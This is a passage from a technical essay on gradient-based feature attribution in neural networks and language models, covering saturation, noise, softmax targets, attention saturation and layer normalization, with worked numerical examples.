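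In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) found that deep networks can behave like this. They fed single numbers to untrained ReLU networks and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced points. With 24 layers, the gradients looked like white noise, so the gradient at one point was almost unrelated to the gradient at the next. They also proved that in plain networks the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs halves with every layer.

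Transformers should suffer less from this because each layer adds its output to a running vector instead of replacing it. Balduzzi and colleagues found that such additions, combined with normalization, keep a correlation of about 0.1 even in a 100-layer network. Their analysis also covers only untrained networks, and they expected shattering to decrease during training. So their results are a reason to check language models for noisy gradients, but not evidence that trained ones have them.

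The natural remedy for noise is to average the gradient over points close to the input. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, do this by adding random noise to the input n times:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σₖ ∇F(x + εₖ), for k = 1, …, n

Each εₖ is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov et al. found that an image classifier's gradient at a single pixel could change greatly when the image changed too little for a person to notice. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image produced clearer pictures of what the classifier responded to, though they judged this by eye and called their explanation a conjecture.

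SmoothGrad suggests a test for telling noise from saturation. Averaging gradients close to the input should help as much as averaging them along the whole path to the baseline if the problem is noise, but not if it is saturation, because then the nearby gradients are small too. In the noisy example, the average slope between 0.9 and 1.1 is 1, which gives the correct score. In the ReLU example, the average slope between 1.8 and 2.2 is still 0.

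The test works only if the noise stays close to the input. With σ = 1, about 16% of the samples around x = 2 in the ReLU example fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so SmoothGrad returns about 0.16 instead of 0. More generally, *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) describes SmoothGrad as approximately the plain gradient plus terms that depend on higher derivatives and on σ.

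It is easy to add too much noise to text. Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of the input values. If the 4,096 numbers in an embedding followed a bell curve, this noise would be roughly 0.7 to 1.4 times as long as the embedding, so the noisy copies would not be close to the input.

Ding and Koehn compared the methods on a 16-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural. An attribution passed if its highest-scoring noun matched the model's prediction in number, whether or not that prediction was correct. On newspaper sentences, the plain gradient multiplied by the input passed 55% of the time, integrated gradients 73% and SmoothGrad 84%. SmoothGrad also beat integrated gradients on the other three datasets.

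These results fit noise better than saturation, but they are weak evidence. The test checks whether scores favor the nouns a grammarian would expect, whether or not the model used those nouns. Ding and Koehn also scaled the noise to the size of the whole embedding matrix, so they may have averaged gradients over points far from the original input. On the QRNN, another type of network, integrated gradients did best on three of the four datasets.

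Noise also affects integrated gradients. In the sine example, 50 steps put every sampled point where the slope is 0, so the score is 0 when it should be 1. The completeness check detects this error, and using 100 steps corrects it. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) changes how much weight each gradient on the path gets, to suppress such noise.

### A target at its own minimum

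Sometimes the gradient is zero because of the choice of target. Someone who wants to explain the whole prediction, and not just one answer, might measure how far the output distribution moves when the input changes. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let pⱼ be the probability that the model now gives token j, held fixed, and let qⱼ(e) be its probability when the embeddings are e. The divergence and its gradient are

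D(e) = Σⱼ pⱼ × log(pⱼ / qⱼ(e))

∂D/∂e = −Σⱼ (pⱼ / qⱼ) × ∂qⱼ/∂e

At the real input, qⱼ equals pⱼ for every token, so each ratio is 1 and the gradient reduces to minus the gradient of Σⱼ qⱼ. That sum is always 1, so every input token gets a gradient of exactly zero, for any model. The divergence is never negative and equals zero at the real input, so the real input is a minimum.

In the toy classifier for "dull but charming", the gradient of the KL divergence is zero at all three words, even though removing "charming" lowers the logit difference from 2 to −1.5 and the probability of "positive" from 0.88 to 0.18, a divergence of 1.16. The logit difference is linear, so nothing saturates before the softmax.

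A simple test is to switch the target to the logit difference, which restores the gradient of (3, 1) at every word. Another is to move the input slightly, say a tenth of the way from "charming" to the baseline. Extrapolating the slope of the divergence at that point over the full distance gives a change of about 0.15, whereas in the ReLU example the slope is still exactly zero.

This problem is well known outside attribution. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) looks for the small input changes that most disturb a model's predictions. It uses the curvature of the divergence because the divergence's gradient is always zero at the original input. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. Near the minimum, the divergence grows with the square of the change, and the paper calculates the most important part of this growth from the logits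 with a single backward pass.

Integrated gradients also avoids this problem, because the gradient is not zero at the other points on the path. If only "charming" changes, its score is −1.16, which is negative because the divergence falls to zero as the word is restored. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses integrated gradients to score connections inside a language model. The paper presents the method as a remedy for zero gradients in general and illustrates it with a flat curve, so a reader could easily mistake the zero gradient of the KL divergence for saturation.

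Curvature helps much less with saturation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) estimates the effect of changing an internal part of a model from the gradient plus a curvature term, and flags the gradient estimate as unreliable if the curvature term is relatively large. For the KL divergence, the curvature term alone predicts that removing "charming" would produce a divergence of 0.64, over half the true value. But for the smooth saturating function 1 − exp(−x) at x = 10, setting x to 0 lowers the output by almost 1, while the two terms together predict a fall of only 0.003. The gradient estimate would still be flagged, because the curvature term is five times as large. Zhang and Wang's version for large changes divides the distance into several steps, so like integrated gradients it uses points away from the real input.

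The table shows the usual pattern for a word that matters to the prediction.

| Cause | Gradient | Single ablation | Joint ablation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Near zero at the input and around it | Large change | Large change | Usually credits the word |
| Redundancy | Near zero at the input and around it | Little or no change | Large change | May split the credit or give it all to one word |
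| Cancellation within a word | Long vector, but its products with the embedding sum to about zero | Change, unless the effects also cancel over the full distance | Usually a change | Can recover the change that the plain gradient misses |
| Noise | Erratic, and small only by chance | Large change | Large change | Credits the word if there are enough steps |
| KL divergence at its minimum | Exactly zero for every token, but not nearby | Divergence rises | Divergence usually rises | Scores sum to minus the divergence at the baseline |

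## Confident predictions and the output softmax

The softmax that turns logits into probabilities is the most obvious place for a language model to saturate. A probability cannot rise above 1, so once the model is nearly certain of its answer, small changes to the prompt barely change the probability. Analysts usually want to compare tokens, and this saturation does little harm to the comparison because it shrinks the scores of all the tokens together. Saturation deeper in the network is more harmful because it can shrink one token's score without shrinking the others.

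### Four targets and their slopes

Let a be the answer to explain, j any other token in the vocabulary, and S the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, so that pₐ = exp(zₐ)/S. Raising zₐ raises both the numerator and S, so the quotient rule gives

∂pₐ/∂zₐ = exp(zₐ)/S − exp(zₐ)²/S² = pₐ(1 − pₐ)

Raising zⱼ raises only S, which lowers pₐ:

∂pₐ/∂zⱼ = −exp(zₐ)exp(zⱼ)/S² = −pₐpⱼ

Dividing both slopes by pₐ gives the slopes of the log-probability. The last two targets in the table come before the softmax, so their slopes are constant.

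| Target | Slope in the answer's own logit | Slope in another token's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Probability pₐ | pₐ(1 − pₐ) | −pₐpⱼ |
| Log-probability log pₐ | 1 − pₐ | −pⱼ |
| Logit zₐ | 1 | 0 |
| Logit difference zₐ − zₖ | 1 | −1 for token k, 0 for the rest |

The next table shows how quickly the first two slopes fall as the model becomes confident. The second column gives the answer's lead in logits if there is only one other possible answer.

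| p | Lead in logits | p(1 − p) | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| 0.9999 | 9.2 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The slope of the probability, p(1 − p), is 2,500 times smaller at p = 0.9999 than at p = 0.5. The slope of the log-probability, 1 − p, is 5,000 times smaller, so taking the logarithm does not help with a confident prediction. It does help when the probability is very low. At p = 0.0001, the slope of the probability is again about 0.0001, but the slope of the log-probability is 0.9999. Someone who wants to know why a confident model rejected "negative" can therefore use the log-probability of "negative" without this shrinkage.

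### A factor that every token shares

Suppose there are only two possible answers, and let d be the logit of the first minus the logit of the second. The probability of the first is then p = sigmoid(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)), and the chain rule gives

gradient of p at token i = p(1 − p) × gradient of d at token i

The factor p(1 − p) multiplies the gradient at every token by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking or relative sizes of the tokens' gradients, however complicated the network that computes d. The same is true for the log-probability, where the factor is 1 − p.

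Take p = sigmoid(d), where d = 6x₁ + 4x₂ − 3, at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). Here d is 7, so p is 0.9991 and the gradient factor p(1 − p) is 0.00091.

| Method and target | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, logit difference | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Gradient × input, probability | 0.0055 | 0.0036 | 1.5 |
| Integrated gradients, probability | 0.571 | 0.381 | 1.5 |
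| Ablation, probability | 0.268 | 0.047 | 5.8 |

Both features are saturated: ablating x₁ changes the probability by 49 times its gradient × input score, and ablating x₂ changes it by 13 times its score. Integrated gradients gives larger scores, which sum to the rise in probability from 0.047 to 0.999. But gradient × input already gave scores in the same 3 to 2 ratio, so integrating doesn't help an analyst who only wants to rank the features in this example. Applying gradient × input to the logit difference instead of the probability would also give larger scores, with no extra computation.

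Ablation gives a different ratio because removing a feature moves d a long way along the sigmoid curve. Removing x₁ lowers d to 1 and the probability to 0.73, while removing x₂ lowers d only to 3 and the probability to 0.95. With the logit difference as the target, ablation would also give 6 and 4.

Liu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a different target, the model's confidence. They measure it by the length of the final vector, which sets how sharply the probabilities peak. Another possible target is entropy, a standard measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Liu and colleagues show that if only the length of the final vector varies, the gradient of the entropy is the gradient of that length times a factor shared by all tokens, so both targets rank the tokens identically.

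The size of the scores matters when an analyst compares or adds up several predictions. Averaging raw scores over many prompts gives most of the weight to prompts with less confident predictions. The same happens within an answer of several tokens, because Captum's default target is the sum of their log-probabilities, and each has its own factor of one minus the token's probability. If the first token has a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.9999, the factors are 0.5 and 0.0001, so the combined scores almost entirely reflect the first token. Rescaling each prediction's scores before combining them avoids this.

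### Integrated gradients and the choice of target

The factor p(1 − p) is fixed at any single input, but it changes with the probability along the path of integrated gradients. It is largest where p is near 0.5, so integrated gradients of the probability give the most weight to the gradient of d there. This made no difference in the example because d was linear and its gradient was the same everywhere.

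If the logit difference is instead d = 6x₁ + 8x₂² − 3, with the same input and baseline, the choice of target can reverse the ranking from integrated gradients. Gradient × input gives x₁ and x₂ attributions of 6 and 16 on d, and the same ratio on the probability. Integrated gradients gives 6 and 8 on d, but 0.51 and 0.44 on the probability. The probability is most sensitive to d about a third of the way along the path, where the slope of d in x₂ is still slightly smaller than the slope in x₁. By the time x₂ has its full effect, the probability is close to 1 and barely changes with d.

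Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, describe this as a possible benefit, since it can mute the gradients in the flat part of the path. They add that the muting depends on the final probability. If the probability levels off well below 1, the factor stays large and mutes those gradients very little.

A small experiment with images fits this account. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) compared heatmaps for the probability and the log-probability of the same answer. With Grad-CAM, which takes gradients at one input, they could barely see a difference in the example they show, as expected, since the two gradients differ only by a factor of p. The heatmaps differed when they used a variant that integrates along a path.

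### More than two answers

A language model chooses among its whole vocabulary, but the two-answer formula carries over. *Rethinking Neural Nonlinearity as Gating* (2026) uses a well-known identity that writes any softmax probability as a sigmoid:

pₐ = sigmoid(zₐ − L), where L = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) over all j other than a

L combines the logits of all the rivals into one number, and zₐ − L plays the part of d. Differentiating gives

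gradient of pₐ at token i = pₐ(1 − pₐ) × (gradient of zₐ − Σⱼ wⱼ × gradient of zⱼ)

with wⱼ = pⱼ/(1 − pₐ). The common factor is still there, and it now multiplies a contrast between the answer and its rivals. The weights wⱼ sum to 1, and each rival's weight is its share of the probability that the answer did not get. If "positive", "negative" and "mixed" have logits of 4, 2 and 1, for example, "negative" has a weight of 0.73 in the contrast and "mixed" 0.27.

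The main alternative to a near-certain prediction can be another spelling of the same word. For example, if the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9999 and most of the remaining 0.0001 goes to "Positive", the contrast between them mainly explains why the model chose a lowercase "p". The words that made the review sound positive raise both logits about equally, so they get little credit, even though nothing is wrong with the gradient. An analyst could easily blame saturation, but integrating the gradients would not fully fix the problem. It is better to choose the alternative deliberately or to add up the probabilities of the different spellings first.

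Wang and Wang proposed this weighted contrast for image classifiers in 2022. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated their experiments in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. On nine classifiers, they nudged the pixels of photographs along each kind of gradient. The logit gradient raised the logit, while the weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy. A contrast with only the strongest rival class also worked.

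They also tested heatmaps on photographs of birds where the model gave its second choice a probability above 0.1. On average, the second species had 0.29 of the top two species' combined probability. When they kept the regions that Grad-CAM marked as favouring the second species and blurred the rest, its share rose to 0.46 with heatmaps for the logit and to 0.76 with heatmaps for the probability. These were uncertain predictions about images, so the numbers do not carry over to confident language models. But they show that heatmaps for the logit and the probability can highlight different parts of an input for reasons unrelated to saturation.

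### Saturation before the output

The picture changes if a function flattens inside the network, before the evidence from different words comes together. Consider a logit difference

y = tanh(5x₁) + 0.5x₂

at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). The function tanh rises steeply around zero and levels off at 1. At x₁ = 1 it has almost reached 1, so its slope is close to zero.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
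|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.0009 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Ablation | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Gradient × input ranks x₂ far above x₁, although x₁ contributes twice as much. Changing the target cannot correct this, because y is already a logit difference. Passing y through a sigmoid would multiply both scores by the same factor, so their ratio would not change.

The gradient at a word is a sum over all the routes from that word to the target, and each route contributes the product of the slopes along it. The slope of the output softmax is part of every route, so it shrinks all the products by the same factor. A flat function inside the network affects only the routes that pass through it, and one word may depend on those routes much more than another. Integrated gradients can help with this saturation inside the network.

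Image classifiers saturate before the output softmax. Sundararajan and colleagues expected some readers to attribute the saturation they found in 2016 to the softmax, so they also plotted the logit. It levelled off too, as did the activations of intermediate layers. Over 2,500 photographs, Miglani and colleagues found that the logit reached 90% of its total rise at an average α of 0.28 in one classifier, 0.38 in another and 0.49 in a third. In a transformer, the softmax inside attention is an obvious possible cause of saturation before the output softmax.

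### Explaining the logit

The usual advice for avoiding saturation at the output is to explain the logit rather than the probability. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend this for DeepLIFT, and it removes the factor p(1 − p) from the gradient. But it also removes the comparison with competing tokens, so the quantity being explained is no longer tied to the model's prediction.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, make this objection precise. Adding the same function g of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. But it changes the gradient of each logit by the gradient of g, which can be anything. Gradient explanations of the same logit can therefore be completely different for two models that always make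 the same predictions.

This can happen even in the toy classifier for "dull but charming". If its total is the logit of "positive" and the logit of "negative" is fixed at 0, the three words score −2.0, 0.2 and 3.5. If we then add 100 times the first embedding number of "but", which is 0.1, to both logits, each logit rises by 10 and the probabilities do not change. However, "but" now scores 10.2 and appears to be the most important word in the review. Integrated gradients gives the same 10.2, because this classifier is linear.

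Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, did the same to a real image classifier. They changed every logit by adding ten times the total activation in the top left corner of a late layer. The classifier's output probabilities did not change, but the Grad-CAM heatmaps computed from the logit moved to the top left corner, whether the class was a football, a maze or a dog. The heatmaps computed from the probability did not move. Further training would not undo the change, because the loss does not depend on the shift.

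The objection matters even for models nobody has tampered with, since training on the loss leaves the shift undetermined. Yet the logit gradients of ordinary image classifiers often pick out sensible parts of the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because logits also carry information about how typical an image is of its class. Training classifiers to capture this information better made their logit gradients more informative, and training them to capture it worse had the opposite effect. If they are right, the gradient of a logit partly reflects what makes an image typical of its class, rather than why the model preferred that class to another. For the same reason, they recommend using the probability or the accuracy, not the logit, to measure the effect of deleting pixels.

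In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas generally favour the probability, since the model is trained on it. They think methods whose gradients vanish when the model is confident may be an exception and do better with logits. This exception is hard to justify for a heatmap of a single prediction, because the factor that shrinks the gradients is the same across the input, so it changes the heatmap's overall brightness and not its pattern. Their advice to use probabilities with integrated gradients is better supported, but the attributions then depend mostly on the part of the path where the model is undecided.

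### Contrasting two answers

A logit difference avoids both problems. Anything added to both logits cancels, and the difference has slopes of 1 and −1 with respect to the two logits, however confident the model is. It is also easy to interpret because it equals log(pₐ/pₖ), the log of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, argue that language models need contrastive explanations because every prediction involves several decisions at once. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Gradient × input usually gives the most credit to the last word of a prompt, here "from". That word calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it does not explain why the model chose "barking". Yin and Neubig subtract the output for a second word, the foil, from the output for "barking" before taking the gradient.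 "Dog" then gets credit when the foil is "crying", and "stop" gets credit when the foil is "walking".

They tested the idea on pairs of sentences that differ by one word and of which only one is grammatical, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence with "herself". Simple rules marked the word that determines which is correct, here "teenagers". On GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally agreed with these rules better than ordinary scores, which did not always do better than random numbers. The advantage of contrastive scores tended to grow with the distance between the marked word and the prediction. In a separate study, contrastive explanations made people better at guessing which of two words the model had predicted.

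The grammar test has the same weakness as Ding and Koehn's, since the model may have used words other than the marked one. The case for contrasts does not depend on this test, because a shift common to two logits always cancels in their difference. Logit differences have since become a common target for attribution. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), for example, divides the logit difference between an answer and a foil among the words of the prompt in models from the GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM families.

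An older remedy for the common shift is to compare the answer with the average of all the classes. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) does this by subtracting the average weight over all classes from each weight of the final layer, which removes anything that raises every logit equally. But in a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, verbs ending in "-ing" barely affect the average, so "from" would keep nearly all its credit for "barking". Similarly, Eriksson and colleagues found that heatmaps for birds looked almost the same with the average subtracted as they did for the logit alone.

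The analyst still has to choose the foil, and different foils give different scores for the same prediction. When there is no natural choice, the log-odds, log(pₐ/(1 − pₐ)), are a useful compromise. They equal zₐ − L, so their gradient is the weighted contrast with all the rivals, without the factor that shrinks the probability's gradient. Gradient × input ranks the words in the same order for the log-odds as for the probability.

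### Capped logits and rounding

Some models flatten the logits themselves. *Gemma 2* (2024), the report by Google DeepMind's Gemma Team on its open models of that name, describes an extra step before the softmax:

capped logit = 30 × tanh(raw logit / 30)

The cap keeps every logit between −30 and 30. Its slope is 1 at zero and falls as the raw logit grows in size. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared pairs of prompts with different answers and looked at the model's final state halfway between the two. There, the raw logits of the two answers were typically about 42 in size, where the cap's slope is only 0.22.

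The cap can also change how input words rank, because its slope differs from logit to logit. Raw logits of 42 and 36 become 26.6 and 25.0, with slopes of 0.22 and 0.31. A word that raises both raw logits by 1 therefore lowers the capped difference by about 0.09 but leaves the raw difference unchanged. That reduction affects Gemma 2's prediction, so the target should be the difference between the capped logits.

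Its practical importance seems modest. Tanyel and Ayvaz used the gradient halfway between two final states to estimate the effect of swapping one for the other. The estimate was typically off by about 6% with the cap and 3% without it. The 3% error is in line with other models. Estimating from the gradient at the real input requires extrapolating further and may be less accurate.

Rounding can reduce the gradient to exactly zero. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with no values between 0.996 and 1, so any probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1. In the example with p = 0.9991, a program that computes p(1 − p) from the rounded probability gets a gradient of zero for both features, and their 3 to 2 ratio is lost.

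With a full softmax, the slope in the answer's own logit can become zero while the slopes in the rivals' logits, −pₐpⱼ, stay nonzero, because bfloat16 can represent very small numbers. This is worse than a zero gradient because it ranks the words only by their effect on the rivals. In 32-bit arithmetic this happens only when the answer leads all its rivals combined by about 17 logits. Computing the softmax in 32 bits therefore solves the problem for most predictions, and using a logit difference avoids it altogether.

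## Attention and layer normalization inside the transformer

Unlike the output softmax, the softmax inside attention can shrink the credit of some words without shrinking that of others. Layer normalization can also bring gradient × input close to zero, even when the output is not flat, because terms within each word's embedding cancel.

### What a head copies and where it looks

Each transformer layer contains several attention heads that work side by side. At every position, a head computes a query, a key and a value from the running vector. To gather information for position i, it compares that position's query with the key at each position j and gets a score:

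aⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Here d is the number of entries in each key. A softmax turns the scores into weights sⱼ, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ sⱼvⱼ. A word can therefore affect the output through its value, which supplies information, or through its query or key, which help determine the weights.

Kramár and colleagues point out that if only one key varies, its attention weight sⱼ is a sigmoid of its score, just as an answer's probability is a sigmoid of its logit. The slope is therefore sⱼ(1 − sⱼ), which is only about 0.001 at a weight of 0.999. Any credit for the choice of position is multiplied by this slope. Credit for the copied information passes through the value instead and is multiplied by sⱼ, which is almost 1 for a position that gets nearly all the attention.

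Take the prompt "The sentiment of the review 'dull but charming' is". Suppose that a head at the end of the prompt reads from "charming" because the earlier word "sentiment" has shaped its query. Let x₁ be the strength of "sentiment" in the query and x₂ the praise in the value of "charming", and let the target be

y = sigmoid(7x₁) × x₂

at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). The key of "charming" stays fixed, and the head's only alternative is a position with a score and a value of zero. The weight on "charming" is then 0.999.

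| Method | "sentiment" (x₁) | "charming" (x₂) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.006 | 0.999 | 1.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.098 | 0.901 | 0.999 |
| Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Ablation | 0.499 | 0.999 | 1.498 |

Removing "sentiment" halves the head's weight on "charming" and lowers the target by 0.499, which is 78 times the gradient × input score for "sentiment". "Sentiment" is therefore saturated, but "charming" is not.

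Integrated gradients gives "sentiment" 15 times as much credit as gradient × input does, but that is still only a tenth of the total. The inputs for both words are scaled up together along the path, and the attention weight rises early. At α = 0.4, the weight has already reached 0.94, while the praise it multiplies is at 40% of its final strength. The Shapley value gives "sentiment" a quarter of the credit, because in half of its orderings "sentiment" is added after "charming" is already at full strength. Integration reduces the effect of saturation here, but how much credit it restores depends on what else changes along the path.

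In a real model, "sentiment" would also act through other heads and layers. Its gradient would be small only if most of those routes were flat or cancelled each other out.

### Recomputing the softmax

Kramár and colleagues correct for saturated attention when they estimate the effect of replacing a query or key with the one from another prompt. The ordinary gradient estimate treats everything after the query or key as linear. Their correction recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model:

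estimated effect = Σₖ (s′ₖ − sₖ) × ∂F/∂sₖ

where s′ₖ are the weights after the replacement. In the example, replacing the query so that x₁ = 0 lowers the weight from 0.999 to 0.5. The slope of the target with respect to the weight is x₂ = 1, so the estimate is −0.499. This is exactly right, because nothing after the softmax is nonlinear in the weight.

Recomputing also corrects overestimates. If a position has a weight of 0.5 and the new key lowers its score by 10, the slope of 0.25 predicts that the weight will fall by 2.5, but it can fall by at most 0.5.

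Rerunning the whole model for every replacement would be even more accurate, but a large model has too many parts. For example, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. The correction handles all the queries and keys together with less computation than two forward passes. For keys, the computation in a naive version would grow with the cube of the prompt's length, but Kramár and colleagues found a method in which it grows with the square, as in ordinary attention.

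They tested the correction on Pythia-12B, an open language model, by ranking its attention parts by true effect and by estimated effect for a pair of prompts. The plain gradient ranked many important parts far too low, especially queries and keys. For many of these, replacing the part greatly changed an attention weight, as saturation would predict, and the correction moved many of them up. This is good evidence that saturated attention makes the plain gradient underestimate important parts of a trained language model.

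The correction provides weaker evidence about input words, because an embedding influences queries and keys at many positions and in every layer, while the correction changes only one query or key at a time. Scoring words with it would require a rule for combining these separate changes.

### When several positions carry the same information

A score can also have a tiny gradient when the head divides its attention between positions that carry similar information. If one position loses weight, the softmax shifts that weight to the others, so the output barely changes. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen et al., 2025) calls this attention self-repair.

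Their proof starts with gₖ = ∂z/∂sₖ, the rate at which a logit z would rise if position k got more weight. Raising the score aⱼ raises its own weight at the rate sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) and lowers every other weight at the rate sⱼsₖ. By the chain rule,

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ(1 − sⱼ)gⱼ − Σₖ sⱼsₖgₖ, for k ≠ j

Because the weights sum to 1, 1 − sⱼ equals the sum of the other weights. Substituting that sum gives

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ), for k ≠ j

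If sⱼ is close to 1, all the other weights sₖ are tiny, so the gradient vanishes through saturation. When several positions share the attention, the gradient can still vanish if the differences gⱼ − gₖ are close to zero.

Edin and colleagues illustrate this with three positions that have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 1. If the output is also the target, each gₖ equals the value at that position, and the gradient for the first score is

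0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0

Removing the first score moves all the attention to the second position, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Removing both scores moves the attention to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, but scores of 10, 10 and 0 give the third position a weight close to it. If the output is the combined weight on the first two positions, lowering the first score by 20 changes it only from 0.99998 to 0.99995, while lowering both of the first two scores by 20 changes it to 0.0001.

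This is redundancy rather than saturation in the strict sense, because replacing either score alone has almost no effect.

Redundant scores can still saturate an input word. Suppose an earlier word in the prompt shapes the query, so that the scores are 10x, 10x and 0 with x = 1. Setting x to 0 lowers both nonzero scores and reduces the output from 1 to 0.67, but gradient × input attributes only 0.0002 to the word. The words at the two attended positions avoid this problem because they still get 0.5 each through their values.

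To find cases in real models, Edin and colleagues examined the set of weights that each head produces. They counted a set as self-repair if it met three criteria:

- At least one weight was in the top 1% by importance, measured as sⱼ × gⱼ.
- At least two positions had a weight above 0.01.
- The standard deviation of g across those positions was less than a tenth of its mean.

Every input contained such cases, with averages of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. The models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and had 1 to 9 billion parameters. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together consistently changed the output more than the sum of the changes from removing each one separately, which confirms that each score compensated for the other's removal.

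The counts do not show how common self-repair is. Edin and colleagues chose the thresholds only to get a countable set of examples to plot, and the counts are not given as a share of any total. The average text length ranged from 78 tokens for tweets to 1,184 for reading-comprehension questions, and a head has more chances to divide its attention in a longer text. Even for a 78-token text, a model with 16 layers of 32 heads produces about 40,000 sets of attention weights.

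Edin and colleagues' remedy is to flatten the attention weights during the backward pass by dividing the scores by 2 before the softmax. With scores of 10, 10 and 0, this raises the third weight from 0.00002 to 0.003. The formula for the first score's gradient then gives 0.0017 instead of 0.00001. The result approximates the effect of changing several scores together. They acknowledge that this is the right quantity only if the change in question would affect all of those scores, which they assume.

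### Why normalization makes gradient × input vanish

Layer normalization takes a vector x, subtracts the mean of its numbers and divides by their standard deviation:

LN(x)ⱼ = γⱼ × (xⱼ − mean(x)) / √(var(x) + ε) + βⱼ

The model learns γ and β in training, and ε is a tiny constant, such as 10⁻⁵, that prevents division by zero. Llama models use a simpler version called RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square of the numbers. Both versions normalize each position in the text separately.

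Multiplying x by a positive number c multiplies the top of the fraction and the standard deviation by c. If we ignore ε, the two cancel and LN(cx) = LN(x). A target F that depends on x only through its normalized version therefore satisfies

F(cx) = F(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to c and setting c to 1 gives

x · ∇F(x) = 0

The gradient is perpendicular to x, and gradient × input, which is exactly this product, is zero.

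Apart from a constant factor, RMSNorm divides a vector by its length, so it turns (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8). If the target is the first normalized number, 0.6, its gradient with respect to the input is (0.128, −0.096). Raising the first input number raises the target, but raising the second lowers it by making the vector longer. Multiplying each input number by its gradient gives 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to zero.

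If a model normalizes every embedding immediately and uses only the result, changing an embedding's length does not change the output. Gradient × input is therefore zero for every token, however much the prediction depends on it. If the model uses full layer normalization, the components of each token's gradient also sum to zero, because adding the same amount to every component of an embedding does not change its normalized version.

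None of this requires saturation. In the example, the gradient has a length of 0.16 and the embedding is 5 away from zero, so a slope of this size could change the target by up to 0.8, which is more than the actual change of 0.6. The cause is cancellation within a word, but here it affects every word at once.

Scale invariance also determines the gradients along the path of integrated gradients from a zero baseline. Differentiating F(αx) = F(x) with respect to x gives

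∇F(αx) = ∇F(x) / α

Shrinking (3, 4) to (0.3, 0.4) leaves the target at 0.6 but makes the gradient ten times as long. A plot of the target against α therefore levels off almost immediately, as it would with extreme saturation, but the gradients keep growing towards the baseline until ε limits them. Plotting the length of the gradient as well as the target distinguishes this effect from saturation.

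The products still cancel at every point on this path except very close to the baseline, where ε matters. Suppose the numbers in an embedding have a mean square of 1, ε is 10⁻⁵, and the target is proportional to the normalized embedding. The target then reaches 90% of its final value by α = 0.007. Fifty evenly spaced steps, starting at α = 0.02, recover only about 3% of the total. The completeness check would reveal the error, but fixing it would take far more steps or a different spacing.

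Comparing a word with another word avoids the cancellation. If the baseline is (4, 3) instead of zero, the target at the baseline is 0.8, so the true difference is −0.2. Multiplying the gradient at (3, 4) by the difference between the two vectors gives −0.224, which is a good estimate. A zero baseline is a poor choice here because moving from the input to zero changes only the vector's length, which normalization ignores.

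### What breaks the cancellation

Real models depart from this ideal in several ways. One is through ε, whose effect depends on the size of the embeddings. For a target proportional to the normalized embedding, the share of the credit that remains is ε divided by the sum of ε and the embedding's mean square. With ε at 10⁻⁵, this share is 0.001% if the mean square is 1, but 9% if it is 0.0001.

Anything that the model adds to an embedding before normalizing it also breaks the invariance. GPT-2 and BERT, an older model that researchers often use for classifying text, add a vector p that represents the word's position. Lengthening the word's embedding e then changes the direction of e + p, and so changes its normalized version. BERT still comes close to the ideal because it normalizes this sum before the first layer. Its gradient is therefore perpendicular to the sum, apart from ε, so that

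e · g ≈ −p · g

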